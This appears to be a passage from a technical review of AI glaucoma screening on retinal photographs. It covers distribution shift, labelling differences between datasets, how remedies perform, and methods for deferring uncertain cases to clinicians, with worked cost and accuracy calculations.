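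Short sight can tilt the optic disc, which then looks oval in a photograph. *Automated Optic Disc Tilt Classification in Fundus Photographs* (2026) cites earlier work in which neural networks were markedly less accurate at telling normal, glaucomatous and otherwise diseased discs apart when the discs were tilted. The paper's own program outlines the disc and divides its longest diameter by the diameter at right angles to it. A ratio of 1.3 or more counts as tilt.

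The program found tilt in 7.5% of 2,448 photographs from a Seoul hospital. The rate was 9.7% in the normal group and 3.9% in the glaucoma group, but the average ages were 11 and 59, so these rates do not show that tilt is less common in glaucoma. Two ophthalmologists each accepted about 99% of the program's outlines, but the researchers had already excluded photographs with poor focus, glare or motion blur. They did not test whether allowing for tilt makes glaucoma detection more accurate.

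The share of tilted discs could still greatly affect how many healthy people a screening programme wrongly flags. For example, an algorithm with a specificity of 95% on ordinary discs and 70% on tilted ones would wrongly flag about 6% of healthy people if 5% of them had tilted discs, and 12.5% if 30% did, even with the same software and photograph quality.

### The share and stage of disease

A change in the mix of stages changes sensitivity directly, since software misses more early disease than late disease. A change in the share of people with glaucoma works differently. If diseased and healthy eyes look the same in both places, sensitivity, specificity and AUC all stay the same, but a given score no longer means the same thing:

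new odds = old odds × (odds of glaucoma in the new population / odds of glaucoma in the training data)

Suppose half the training photographs show glaucoma and the network gives an eye a score of 0.9, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. In a population where 3.5% of people have glaucoma, the odds before any test are about 0.036 to 1. Multiplying these by 9 gives odds of about 0.33 to 1, or a probability of about 25%. A clinic that read the score as a 90% probability would greatly overestimate the chance of glaucoma.

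Researchers can try to correct for a different mix of diseases by estimating each disease's new share from unlabelled photographs. Sourav and colleagues tried this with their Bangladeshi networks on two outside collections that covered several diseases. The correction helped some single networks but generally made the combined systems less accurate, so the change in disease mix was probably not the main reason those systems had lost accuracy.

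People without glaucoma also differ between datasets. The threshold that best balanced G-RISK's sensitivity and specificity was 0.58 on REFUGE but 0.75 on ODIR, which includes several other eye diseases. A threshold chosen using only glaucomatous and healthy eyes may be too low for a clinic whose patients have many kinds of eye disease.

### The rule behind the labels

The table gives some of G-RISK's results from *A generalizable deep learning regression model for automated glaucoma screening*, all at a referral threshold of 0.70. Each dataset's creators used their own criteria for glaucoma. The German, Australian and PAPILA figures are per person, and the rest are per photograph.

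| Dataset | Basis of the labels | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg Health Study, Germany | Cup, rim and disc size | 0.984 | 94% | 94% |
| Blue Mountains Eye Study, Australia | Visual field, rim and cup | 0.976 | 89% | 93% |
| RIM-ONE DL | Photographs | 0.972 | 85% | 96% |
| AIROGS | Photographs | 0.963 | 94% | 85% |
| REFUGE | Full clinical records | 0.952 | 77% | 99% |
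| PAPILA, suspects counted as healthy | Clinical data | 0.924 | 94% | 70% |
| ACRIMA | Two experts' labels | 0.884 | 73% | 87% |
| ORIGA | Not stated | 0.854 | 68% | 86% |

The Brussels researchers who compared readings of 138 discs wrote that an earlier model had done worst on outside datasets labelled from photographs alone. If so, part of what looks like an effect of new cameras or populations would be an effect of different labels. But the paper they cite for the model, *Accurate prediction of glaucoma from color fundus images* by Hemelings, Elen and colleagues, did not test it on any outside dataset. It reports an AUC of 0.995 on patients from the team's own collection.

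G-RISK's results do not support the remark either. AUCs were high on AIROGS and RIM-ONE DL, where experts labelled the photographs without other tests. The lowest AUC of all, 0.769, came from PAPILA, where ophthalmologists had used clinical data. (The paper's abstract gives 0.854 as the lowest for the public datasets, which overlooks this result.)

The labelling rule nevertheless has a large effect, as PAPILA shows with the same camera and patients. G-RISK's AUC per eye is 0.769 when glaucoma suspects count as referable and 0.882 when they count as healthy. If eyes with glaucoma outscored suspect eyes at least half the time, these figures imply that G-RISK scored a suspect eye higher than a healthy one in only about 52% to 66% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%.

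G-RISK also scores higher when the criteria for glaucoma resemble its own task, which is estimating the VCDR. Cup size was one of the criteria in both population studies. The VCDR alone had an AUC of 0.958 in the Australian study and 0.810 in RIM-ONE r3, an older Spanish collection. The excellent results in the population studies therefore show that G-RISK finds eyes that met those studies' criteria for glaucoma, which is easier than finding glaucoma in eyes with small cups.

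Some of the errors on outside data may be errors in the labels. Three glaucoma experts reviewed 60 cases that G-RISK had misclassified in the German and Australian studies. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.03 to 0.34, and kappa between their majority verdict and the studies' diagnoses was about 0.22. Selecting misclassified cases favors hard ones, so the low agreement is unsurprising, but it leaves uncertain how many of the 60 G-RISK actually got wrong.

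### Why some networks do better away from home

Most of the AIROGS programs scored higher on two outside datasets than on the challenge's test set, and Li and colleagues' network did better on REFUGE than on patients from its original dataset. Other networks fail on new cohorts, as AIROGS-trained networks did on the Indian dataset Chákṣu. Both findings can hold if some outside datasets are harder than others.

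Many public datasets contain good photographs of clear cases because their creators left out suspects and poor pictures. On RIM-ONE r3, for example, G-RISK's AUC was 0.973 for telling 39 eyes with glaucoma from 85 healthy ones. Adding 35 suspects to the eyes without glaucoma lowered it to 0.934, which implies an AUC of only about 0.84 for telling glaucoma from suspects. When a network moves from a screening population with many doubtful discs to a dataset of clear ones, the easier cases can raise its AUC more than the new camera lowers it.

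If the test photographs from a network's original dataset are too easy, they inflate its accuracy. The networks that Sourav and colleagues tested were about 91% accurate across nine diagnoses on Bangladeshi photographs. Before training, the researchers had removed 464 groups of identical photographs with conflicting diagnoses. Of these groups, 167 were labelled both "glaucoma" and "healthy", and 147 both "glaucoma" and "myopia". This took out 27% of the dataset's glaucoma photographs and 36% of its myopia photographs, but only 4% of those with diabetic retinopathy. If the conflicts arose from real doubt about the diagnosis, many of the hardest cases were removed too. The dataset also has no patient identifiers, so photographs of one person may have appeared in both training and testing, which would further inflate the measured accuracy.

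On 800 REFUGE photographs, the researchers' best combined system still detected 95% of glaucoma cases, but it wrongly flagged most healthy eyes. Its specificity was 41%, compared with 93% on the Bangladeshi test photographs. Its AUC was 0.885, so it still ranked the eyes fairly well, and much of the failure came from an upward shift in its scores. RETFound, a general retinal network that the researchers adapted to the same data, had an AUC of 0.816 and a specificity of 8%. On G1020, another public set, the combined system's AUC was 0.51, no better than guessing.

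G-RISK had a specificity of 99% on REFUGE at its fixed threshold, 58 percentage points higher than the other system's. The two results cover slightly different selections of photographs, but that cannot account for so large a gap. Shift is a mismatch between a particular network and a particular set of photographs, so one product's good result on a new dataset is no evidence that another product will do well there.

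Models trained on few photographs are probably more likely to fail on new data. Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared six kinds of model on four public glaucoma collections, two of which had only 650 and 747 photographs. Their most complete model had an average AUC of 0.90 when trained and tested on the same collection, but 0.58 when tested on a collection it wasn't trained on. They judged none of the six fit for use at a new site without local validation or recalibration.

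A large training set does not by itself make a network accurate on new populations. The review *Artificial intelligence in glaucoma* summarises a study by Fan and colleagues, who trained a network on 66,715 photographs from the Ocular Hypertension Treatment Study. Its AUC on three outside sets was between 0.74 and 0.79, and at 95% specificity its sensitivity was only 29% to 42%. G-RISK was trained on about a third as many photographs but scored 0.88 and 0.93 on two of the same sets. The trial photographs used to train Fan's network probably contained little advanced damage, whereas the Leuven clinic photographs used for G-RISK ranged from healthy discs to completely hollowed ones.

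### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to make new photographs resemble the training data. G-RISK's developers located the disc automatically and cropped each 45-degree photograph to 30 degrees around it. Cropping raised the AUC from 0.921 to 0.972 on the AIROGS sample and from 0.937 to 0.952 on REFUGE, though the REFUGE gain was not statistically significant. Cropping corrects for differences in framing, but not for tilted discs or a different definition of glaucoma.

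Developers can also focus a network on the relevant anatomy. Sourav and colleagues added a network that received only the disc region, along with maps of the cup, disc and vessels, and averaged its output with that of their general networks. On REFUGE, this raised the AUC from 0.807 to 0.885 and specificity from 24% to 41%. When they retrained the added network on whole photographs, only 8% of the improvement in balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) remained, so most of the benefit came from focusing on the disc rather than from having one more network. On G1020, adding the disc network did not improve the ranking of eyes.

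More informative labels may help as well. G-RISK was trained on doctors' estimates of the VCDR, which distinguish a slightly enlarged cup from a very large one. It had an AUC of 0.97 on the Australian photographs and 0.95 on REFUGE, while a network of the same design trained only on the labels "glaucoma" and "not glaucoma" had AUCs of 0.76 and 0.87. The Australian comparison favours G-RISK because cup size formed part of the diagnosis there. REFUGE's labels came from full clinical records, so its smaller gap is a better guide to how much the more informative labels help.

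Training on varied data is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it in glaucoma is limited. *A generalised computer vision model for improved glaucoma screening using fundus images* describes a network trained on 18,367 photographs from 19 datasets, covering many cameras and ethnic groups. Its developers suggest that this variety could make the network more widely applicable. To show a benefit, they would need to compare it on new data with a network trained on the same number of photographs of one kind. Pooling datasets also risks teaching a network to recognise the camera, as may have happened with the Los Angeles and Spanish photographs.

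A clinic can fine-tune a network by continuing its training on labelled local photographs. *Deep learning assisted detection of glaucomatous optic neuropathy* reports that a network from one medical centre did poorly on photographs from elsewhere and that fine-tuning could overcome this. If the same people label both the fine-tuning and the test photographs, part of the improvement may come from matching their referral threshold more closely.

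Setting the threshold locally takes less work and can prevent many false alarms. When Sourav and colleagues chose a threshold for 90% specificity on Bangladeshi photographs, specificity on REFUGE was 26%, or about 740 false alarms for every 1,000 healthy eyes. A threshold chosen for 90% specificity on REFUGE itself would cut this to 100, but the network's sensitivity could then be no higher than 70%. On G1020, no threshold would have helped, because the network distinguished eyes with glaucoma from healthy eyes no better than chance.

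A clinic has to examine many more people to measure the software's sensitivity than its specificity, because few people have glaucoma. Measuring a specificity of about 95% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 460 people without glaucoma. Measuring a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 200 people with glaucoma, which means examining about 5,600 people if the prevalence is 3.5%. A single clinic can therefore measure the software's false alarm rate fairly easily, but will usually have to pool data with others to measure how much glaucoma the software misses.

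Local validation can stop a clinic from using a network that does not work there. The test should use the clinic's ordinary patients, including glaucoma suspects and people with tilted discs or other eye diseases. At least a sample of those the software clears should have a full examination. The clinic should recheck the false-alarm rate when it replaces its camera or the developer updates the software, since either change can shift every score even when the photographs look normal.

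## Experiments in which the system passes cases to clinicians

Screening software can decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral. It is hard to predict which cases the software would get wrong and a clinician would get right. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this on stored glaucoma photographs, but in these tests the software's deferrals did not lead any clinician to read a photograph.

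### When passing a case on is worthwhile

The basic rule compares expected costs. The system should pass a case on if

expected cost of the clinician's error + cost of the reading < expected cost of the algorithm's error

The expected cost of an error is its probability multiplied by the harm it does. A missed case normally does more harm than a false alarm, because untreated glaucoma permanently destroys sight. *MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026) assigned a penalty of 2.0 to a missed case and 1.5 to a false alarm. In the main test, the penalty for a reading averaged about 0.26.

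Suppose a photograph has a 40% probability of showing glaucoma. If the algorithm clears the eye, the expected loss from a missed case is 0.4 × 2.0, or 0.80. If it refers the patient, the expected loss from an unnecessary referral is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.90. A clinician with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an expected loss from errors of 0.25. Adding 0.25 for the clinician's reading gives 0.50, which is lower than the algorithm's best option of 0.80, so the system should pass the case on.

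At a probability of 5%, clearing the eye has an expected loss of 0.10, while the clinician's errors alone would have an expected loss of about 0.16, mostly from false alarms. Passing the case on would therefore do more harm than good even if the reading itself added no loss. The table shows how the range of probabilities at which cases are worth passing on depends on the assumptions, with the loss from a false alarm fixed at 1.5.

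| Cost of a missed case | Clinician's sensitivity and specificity | Cost of a reading | Pass on if the probability of glaucoma is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 80% and 90% | 0 | 9–77% |
| 2.0 | 80% and 90% | 0.25 | 23–63% |
| 2.0 | 70% and 80% | 0.25 | 32–53% |
| 15 | 80% and 90% | 0.25 | 3–25% |

A less accurate clinician should receive fewer cases. If a missed case is considered ten times as bad as a false alarm, the whole range of glaucoma probabilities at which the system passes cases to the clinician moves down. Above 25%, the system should then refer the patient at once, because the clinician might wrongly clear the eye.

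The rule requires knowing the clinician's accuracy on the cases the system passes on. That accuracy may be well below the clinician's average, since borderline discs are hard for people too.

### Two ways to apply the rule

The simpler method is to measure the network's uncertainty and pass on every case above a threshold. With a single network, the score itself can supply the measure:

uncertainty = 1 − 2 × |score − 0.5|

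A score of 0.55 gives an uncertainty of 0.90, and a score of 0.98 gives 0.04. Other methods produce several scores for the same photograph and measure how much they vary. An ensemble uses several networks trained from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly while switching off random parts of it. Bayesian neural networks and a related method called SWAG draw many slightly different sets of weights for one network. None of these methods accounts for the clinician, so a threshold on uncertainty works best if clinicians are about equally accurate on all the cases they might receive.

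In trained deferral, the network has a third possible answer, "defer", beside "glaucoma" and "no glaucoma". One common training rule minimises

loss = −log(probability given to the correct diagnosis) − β × log(probability given to "defer")

The developer chooses the weight β. If β is 0.8 and 70% of the eyes with a certain appearance have glaucoma, the average loss for those eyes is lowest when the network divides its probability between "glaucoma", "no glaucoma" and "defer" in the proportions 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8. "Defer" then has the largest share, 44%, so the network passes these eyes to a clinician. In general, a perfectly trained network would defer whenever the likelier diagnosis had a probability below β.

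In theory, then, this version of trained deferral is equivalent to a confidence threshold. It can do more if the training data include clinicians' own decisions, because the network can then learn which kinds of eyes clinicians judge better than it does. Judging by the formula, the method might also be hard to control. With two diagnoses, the network defers no cases if β is below 0.5 and every case if β is above 1. In a screening set where most eyes are very probably healthy, a small increase in β just below 1 could move the network from deferring few cases to deferring nearly all of them.

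### Seven methods on the AIROGS photographs

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared five uncertainty methods with two kinds of trained deferral. They used the 101,442 gradable photographs from the AIROGS screening challenge, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and set aside a tenth for testing. All seven methods used the same basic network design. The table shows their accuracy before any deferral.

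| Method | AUC | Glaucoma photographs classified correctly | Other photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.85 | 49% | 98% |
| Single network's score | 0.81 | 53% | 94% |
| SWAG | 0.84 | 71% | 85% |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.80 | 39% | 96% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.83 | 65% | 89% |
| Trained deferral, one stage | 0.84 | 64% | 85% |
| Trained deferral, two stages | 0.82 | 44% | 98% |

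These classifiers are weak compared with the best program in the AIROGS challenge, which detected 85% of glaucoma cases at 95% specificity, although on a different test set. A stronger network would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to detect, so the ranking of deferral methods might change.

The researchers then measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the photographs each method kept. If a method sends the right cases to clinicians, balanced accuracy should rise as it sends more. It rose for SWAG, the Bayesian network and the single network's score. With Monte Carlo dropout it fell steadily, so a clinic that lowered the threshold to be more cautious would have made the software less accurate on the cases it kept.

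Both forms of trained deferral improved performance at first, but performance began to fall once one form had passed about 15% of photographs to clinicians and the other about 40%. The developers had to train a new model for every deferral rate, and small changes in the penalty setting produced large changes in the rate. They struggled to find any setting that worked for high deferral rates.

The two-stage version, in which a second small network takes the outputs of an ensemble as input, learned to pass mostly glaucoma photographs to clinicians, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When glaucoma is rare and the network misses more than half of it, this shortcut passes on few photographs, many of which would have been misclassified. It might be tolerable in a clinic, since a person should examine probable glaucoma anyway. But balanced accuracy on the remaining photographs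 fell, so the method was not identifying which photographs the network would misclassify.

The uncertainty methods were also hard to use in practice. Their uncertainty values clustered near zero because the networks were overconfident, and a small change in threshold could send every photograph to a person. The Bayesian network's values were so small that setting a usable threshold would have meant adjusting it in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

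Wundram and Baumgartner did not model the clinicians who would receive the cases. Their score improves whenever a method removes photographs it would have misclassified. If clinicians misclassified those photographs just as often, the score would still rise, but the same number of patients would get a wrong result.

The researchers tested the methods on degraded images by adding five levels of blur and five levels of random noise to the test photographs. Blur changed the results little for most methods. Under noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more photographs. The two-stage version got worse at every deferral rate, which means it deferred photographs it would have classified correctly and kept its errors. Lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes made the one-stage version defer fewer cases.

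An unfamiliar camera reduced performance far more than blur did. On photographs from Chákṣu, the Indian dataset with five graders, taken with a device absent from AIROGS, the seven AUCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. The ensemble detected 4% of glaucoma photographs, and SWAG wrongly flagged 79% of the healthy ones. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 24 glaucoma photographs, so the individual AUCs are imprecise, but none of the methods performed acceptably. The researchers therefore did not test deferral on these photographs. A clinic with that camera would have needed people to read every photograph, and it is unknown whether any of the uncertainty measures would have revealed this.

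### How many cases the software can keep

In a larger comparison published in November 2026, *Beyond Accuracy: Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification in Retinal Disease Screening*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues tested several uncertainty measures on three models, using more than 114,000 glaucoma photographs from public datasets. For each measure, they calculated the largest share of photographs a model could keep with an error rate of no more than 5%.

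With a general-purpose vision network, the best way to choose which photographs to pass to clinicians was to run the network on 20 altered copies of each one, with small changes in cropping, orientation and colour, and pass on the photographs whose scores varied most. The network could then keep 60.8% of photographs, compared with 43.7% when the choice was based on the single network's confidence and 17.5% when it was based on the spread of scores in an ensemble, which takes more work to build.

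The same ranking did not hold for every model. One trained with a different loss formula could keep 3.8% of photographs when uncertainty was measured with the altered copies, and 39.4% when it was measured with plain confidence. A developer therefore cannot choose an uncertainty measure based on another product's results. These figures also assume that someone sets the threshold using the test photographs' correct answers, which a clinic would not have.

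An overall error rate of 5% is a poor safety limit for screening. If 3.5% of people have glaucoma, software that clears everyone meets this limit with an error rate of 3.5%, even though it misses every case. A programme needs a separate limit on missed glaucoma among the people its software clears. Neither this comparison nor the earlier one modelled what clinicians would do with the photographs passed to them.

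### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar photographs

A network's scores for "glaucoma" and "no glaucoma" must add up to 100%, and the calculation doesn't include a measure of whether the photograph is unlike the training data. An unfamiliar photograph can therefore land far from the boundary between the two answers and receive a score near 100% for one of them.

A simple hypothetical network scores each disc only by how large the cup appears. It gives a disc with an apparent cup-to-disc ratio of 0.70 a score of 0.50, and one with a ratio of 0.85 a score of 0.95. Uncertainty is highest at a score of 0.50, so the system passes the case with a ratio of 0.70 to a clinician. If a new camera's colours make the same cup look like 0.85, the uncertainty falls to 0.10 and the system keeps the case. Blur can also cause false confidence by making a damaged disc look healthy.

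Running several networks may not solve the problem. If they were all trained on the same photographs, they may all rely on the same colours and make the same mistake with high confidence.

*RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that screens for many retinal diseases on clean and damaged photographs. The system estimates the risk that each of its decisions is unsafe. A decision is unsafe if it wrongly classifies an eye as normal or abnormal, or misses a disease. On clean photographs the average estimate was 36%, which matched the actual rate. Under severe blur the actual rate rose to 72%, but the estimate fell to 13%. A separate check of sharpness, brightness and other photographic features caught many of the blurred photographs. Without this check, the system accepted unsafe decisions on up to 53% of photographs, depending on the type of damage. With it, the highest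 rate for any type was 28%.

The researchers had set the system's threshold on familiar photographs so that unsafe decisions it accepted would make up about 5% of all cases. On an outside dataset with different patients and cameras, the system passed 87.4% of photographs to clinicians, but unsafe acceptances reached 6.8% of all cases. That was more than half of the 12.6% it kept. The high deferral rate therefore did not make the remaining decisions reliable, although some of the apparent errors may come from the dataset's labels, which the researchers derived from diagnostic keywords. One uncertainty measure, based on how much 20 runs with dropout disagreed, was slightly lower on the outside dataset than on the familiar one.

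### Choosing whether to defer, and to whom

Zhan's system is designed to use more than the classifier's confidence in choosing which cases to pass to clinicians. An existing glaucoma classifier first processes the photograph. A small second network, called the router, then receives eight numbers: three directly from the classifier's output, a measure of its uncertainty, the cup-to-disc ratios by height and by area, and estimates of how poor the image is and how much it differs from the classifier's training data. The router also compares the classifier's result with the risk suggested by the cup-to-disc ratios, so a confident "healthy" result for an eye with a very large cup can count as a warning.

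One part of the router estimates the probability that a case should be deferred, and another divides that probability among the readers available for that photograph. The system then chooses the classifier or the reader with the highest probability. If the router gives deferral a probability of 0.6 and splits it equally between two readers, each reader has 0.3 and the classifier has 0.4, so the classifier decides the case even though the total probability of deferral is higher. Extra terms in the training formula penalise sending most cases to one reader. In the main test the busiest reader received 25% of the deferred cases, compared with 88% under one of the rival methods.

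Zhan also set a deferral budget, a limit on the average probability of deferral. Whenever the router exceeds this limit during training, the program raises the penalty for deferring. The classifier was trained only on the Chinese dataset REFUGE, and the test used 899 photographs from REFUGE, Chákṣu and the Singaporean dataset ORIGA.

| Dataset | Photographs | Passed to a reader | Sensitivity, classifier alone | Sensitivity with deferral | Specificity, classifier alone | Specificity with deferral |
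|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUGE | 400 | 24.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 98.3% |
| Chákṣu | 336 | 49.1% | 92.2% | 84.3% | 69.8% | 97.9% |
| ORIGA | 163 | 79.8% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 33.9% | 92.6% |
| All | 899 | 43.7% | 93.2% | 88.7% | 72.5% | 97.3% |

Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 96.0% because false alarms fell from 211 to 21. Missed cases rose from 9 to 15, so there were about 32 fewer false alarms for each additional missed case. Under Zhan's weighting, in which a missed case is only a third worse than a false alarm, this is an excellent trade. With the penalty for readings included, the system still does better than the classifier alone until a missed case is weighted about 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. Some screening programmes might weight it more heavily than that.

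A stricter referral threshold would also have reduced false alarms, without any human readers. But if the classifier's scores followed normal distributions, as signal detection theory often assumes, it would have detected only about 56% of glaucoma cases at a specificity of 97.3%. The readers' decisions therefore provided a benefit that changing the threshold could not.

The published figures also imply that the router sent readers 327 of the 335 photographs the classifier had flagged and 66 of the 564 it had cleared. Those 66 included five of the nine glaucoma cases the classifier had missed. The other four were the only errors among the photographs that readers did not see. The system's other 11 missed cases and all 21 of its false alarms came from the readers' decisions.

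Most of what the system did was send every suspicious photograph to a reader. The router also picked out some of the wrongly cleared eyes, and it did this well, since 8% of the cleared photographs it passed on showed glaucoma, compared with 0.8% of those it kept. Zhan compared the router with five other deferral methods, which were between 92.5% and 94.9% accurate, but not with simply passing on every photograph the classifier flags.

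Averages over ten training runs were slightly worse than the main result, with an accuracy of 94.7% and a sensitivity of 85.1%. Accuracy in those runs also varied with the budget.

| Deferral budget | Cases actually deferred | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.1% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 23.6% | 91.3% |
| 40% | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 41.7% | 94.3% |
| 70% | 47.7% | 94.7% |

Most of the benefit came from passing on the first third of cases. A version trained only to reduce diagnostic errors, with no penalty for requesting readings, passed on 96% of photographs and was less accurate, at 93.4%. Sending easy cases to clinicians gave them more chances to make mistakes.

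### Where the readers' decisions came from

Only Chákṣu supplied real diagnoses by individual readers. For REFUGE, Zhan simulated them from the seven specialists' outlines of the cup and disc. One formula converted the shape of each specialist's outlines into a level of evidence for glaucoma. A second used this evidence to estimate the specialist's chance of being right, which was lower for borderline cup-to-disc ratios. The program then used this chance to decide at random whether the simulated specialist was right, and reversed the true diagnosis if not. It also required a minimum number of the seven to be right about every photograph.

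That last condition removes the cases in which most specialists make the same error. Real readers do make the same errors, as the two experts in the original REFUGE study did.

ORIGA had no readers' decisions, so for each of its photographs Zhan found the seven most similar photographs with the same true diagnosis in the other two datasets and copied the decisions attached to them. Some of those decisions were themselves simulated. Because the photographs were matched by true diagnosis, a reader who was usually right about healthy eyes in the other datasets would usually be right about healthy eyes in ORIGA, even if the ORIGA photographs looked misleading to a person.

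The result that seems strongest is on ORIGA, where deferral raised accuracy from the classifier's 49% to 93% by passing on four-fifths of the photographs. The classifier made no errors on the remaining 33, but with so few photographs its true error rate could be as high as about 9%. The rest of the improvement came from the answers supplied for the deferred photographs. The result shows that the router could identify photographs on which the classifier was unreliable, but it provides little evidence of how well clinicians would read them.

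The Chákṣu result, an increase in accuracy from 73% to 96%, is better evidence because real readers made the decisions. But studies using that dataset usually treat the majority vote of its five graders as the correct answer. If this one did too, the readers' own votes counted towards the correct answer, which would make them look more accurate than they were.

The router also had an advantage it would not have at a new clinic. The classifier was trained only on REFUGE, but the router's training included 686 photographs from Chákṣu and 325 from ORIGA, so it could learn how the classifier fails on each dataset. A fair test of deferral under distribution shift would use a fourth dataset that neither network had processed before.

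### Simpler ways to divide the work

Two studies from Seoul tested fixed rules that need no router. Both used 6,904 photographs and commercial software from VUNO, which employs several of the researchers. Neither included glaucoma, but their results are relevant to any system that leaves some photographs unread.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, simulated a system in which the software clears photographs by itself and specialists read only those it flags. For diabetic retinopathy, specialists had to read about 8% of photographs, while average sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. This rule cannot raise sensitivity, because a patient is referred only if both the software and the specialist find disease. For glaucoma, software with 90% sensitivity and a reader with 80% sensitivity would together find 72% of cases if their errors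 were independent.

The alternative is to have one person read every photograph and call in a second reader when the first disagrees with the software. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, found that this took between 1.02 and 1.11 human readings per photograph, roughly half as many as having two people read every photograph. For macular degeneration, sensitivity was 84%, 92% or 95%, depending on which two of the three specialists worked with the software. For diabetic retinopathy, on which the specialists agreed more closely, the choice of specialists made little difference.

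Kappa among the three specialists was 0.66 for macular degeneration and 0.90 for diabetic retinopathy. Agreement on glaucoma is usually lower than either, so a glaucoma programme that used this rule would probably have more disagreements to settle and larger differences between pairs of readers. For macular degeneration, the human readers overruled 64% to 94% of the software's false alarms but recovered only 3% to 30% of the cases it missed, because both readers had to find a disease that the software had not.

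### What a prospective trial would have to measure

A prospective trial would follow new patients through the whole process, and clinicians would read the deferred photographs as part of their normal work. Their accuracy on stored photographs may not predict how they would perform in this setting. In Zhan's test, about 31% of the deferred photographs showed glaucoma, compared with 15% of the full set. Clinicians who learn that glaucoma is more common among deferred cases may lower their threshold for referral. If they can see the software's score, they may also follow it when it is wrong. The trial should therefore record each clinician's decision before and after the score appears, or randomly assign cases to be read with or without it.

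A full examination should determine whether each person has glaucoma, even among those the software cleared, and this requires a large sample. If 0.5% of the cleared people have glaucoma, measuring that rate to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 3,100 examinations. Photographs on which readers disagree must stay in the analysis. Park and colleagues left out between 6% and 12% of photographs in their macular degeneration analysis because readers disagreed, and the share would probably be larger in glaucoma.

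Clinicians' workload depends on how long deferred cases take to read as well as how many there are. In breast screening, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that replacing one of two human readers with software cut the number of ordinary readings by 46%, but cases needing arbitration rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at another. Assuming, as the study did, that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. A glaucoma trial should time the readings, because borderline discs may take much longer than clear ones.

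Extra readings can also be quick but find few cases of disease. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, software flagged 1,345 cases for an additional human review. Clinicians recalled 55 of these patients and diagnosed 11 extra cancers, about one for every 122 reviews. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading. To decide whether its deferred readings are worthwhile, a glaucoma programme would need the same figures and the number of referred patients who attend their examination.

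Finally, the trial should include several clinics and cameras and report the deferral rate at each. In Zhan's test the rate was 24.5% on the familiar dataset and 79.8% on ORIGA. A programme that screens 10,000 people a year would send about 2,450 cases to clinicians at the first rate and nearly 8,000 at the second. If it had planned for the first rate and got the second, it would have to find more readers, make patients wait or raise the deferral threshold. Raising the threshold would leave the software to decide more cases in the clinic where it is least reliable.

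## The case for automating some readings and not others

A screening programme can let software decide every case, which is uniform automation. Under selective automation, the software decides only the cases it handles reliably, and the others go to a clinician, a repeat photograph or further tests. The argument for selective automation has four premises:

1. The algorithm is much less accurate on some eyes than on others.
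2. The programme can identify those eyes before anyone knows the right answer.
3. The alternative gives better results on those eyes than the algorithm would.
4. The programme can afford the extra work.

If either of the first two is false, a programme might as well choose the clinicians' cases at random. If the third is false, passing cases to clinicians can do harm.

### A worked example with 10,000 eyes

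Suppose a programme screens 10,000 eyes, of which 360 have glaucoma. The accuracy figures below are invented but within the range that studies have reported.

| Group | Eyes | With glaucoma | Algorithm's sensitivity and specificity | Clinicians' sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 240 | 90% and 96% | 86% and 94% |
| Hard | 2,000 | 120 | 60% and 80% | 75% and 90% |

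The next table compares ways of dividing these eyes between the algorithm and clinicians.

| Who decides | Clinicians' readings | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides all | 0 | 72 | 686 |
| Clinicians decide all | 10,000 | 64 | 654 |
| Clinicians decide the hard eyes | 2,000 | 54 | 498 |
| Clinicians decide 1,000 hard and 1,000 easy eyes | 2,000 | 64 | 612 |
| Clinicians decide 2,000 eyes chosen at random | 2,000 | 70 | 680 |
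| Clinicians decide the hard eyes but find only 50% of glaucoma in them | 2,000 | 84 | 498 |

The ideal split misses 18 fewer cases than the algorithm alone and raises 188 fewer false alarms. It also does better than having clinicians read every eye, with a fifth as many clinician readings. Almost all of the gain depends on identifying the hard eyes. Passing on 2,000 eyes at random catches only about two of the 18 cases, and passing on a group in which half the eyes are hard catches about eight.

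If clinicians find only 50% of glaucoma cases in the hard eyes, the split misses 12 more cases than the algorithm alone. They must find at least 60% for the split to miss no more than the algorithm. They might achieve this by lowering their threshold for referral. Under the bell-curve model of signal detection theory, clinicians with 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity could reach 67% sensitivity if they let their specificity fall to 80%, the same as the algorithm's. The split would then miss 64 cases and produce as many false alarms as the algorithm alone.

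### Identifying the hard eyes beforehand

The first premise has good support. *From Algorithm to Care*, a review by Udenia, Gupta and colleagues (2026), reports that the smartphone software tested in *Evaluating real-world performance of an automated offline glaucoma AI* had a sensitivity of 86.9% in early glaucoma and 96.0% in advanced disease. Other networks did much worse on photographs that were blurred or taken with unfamiliar cameras.

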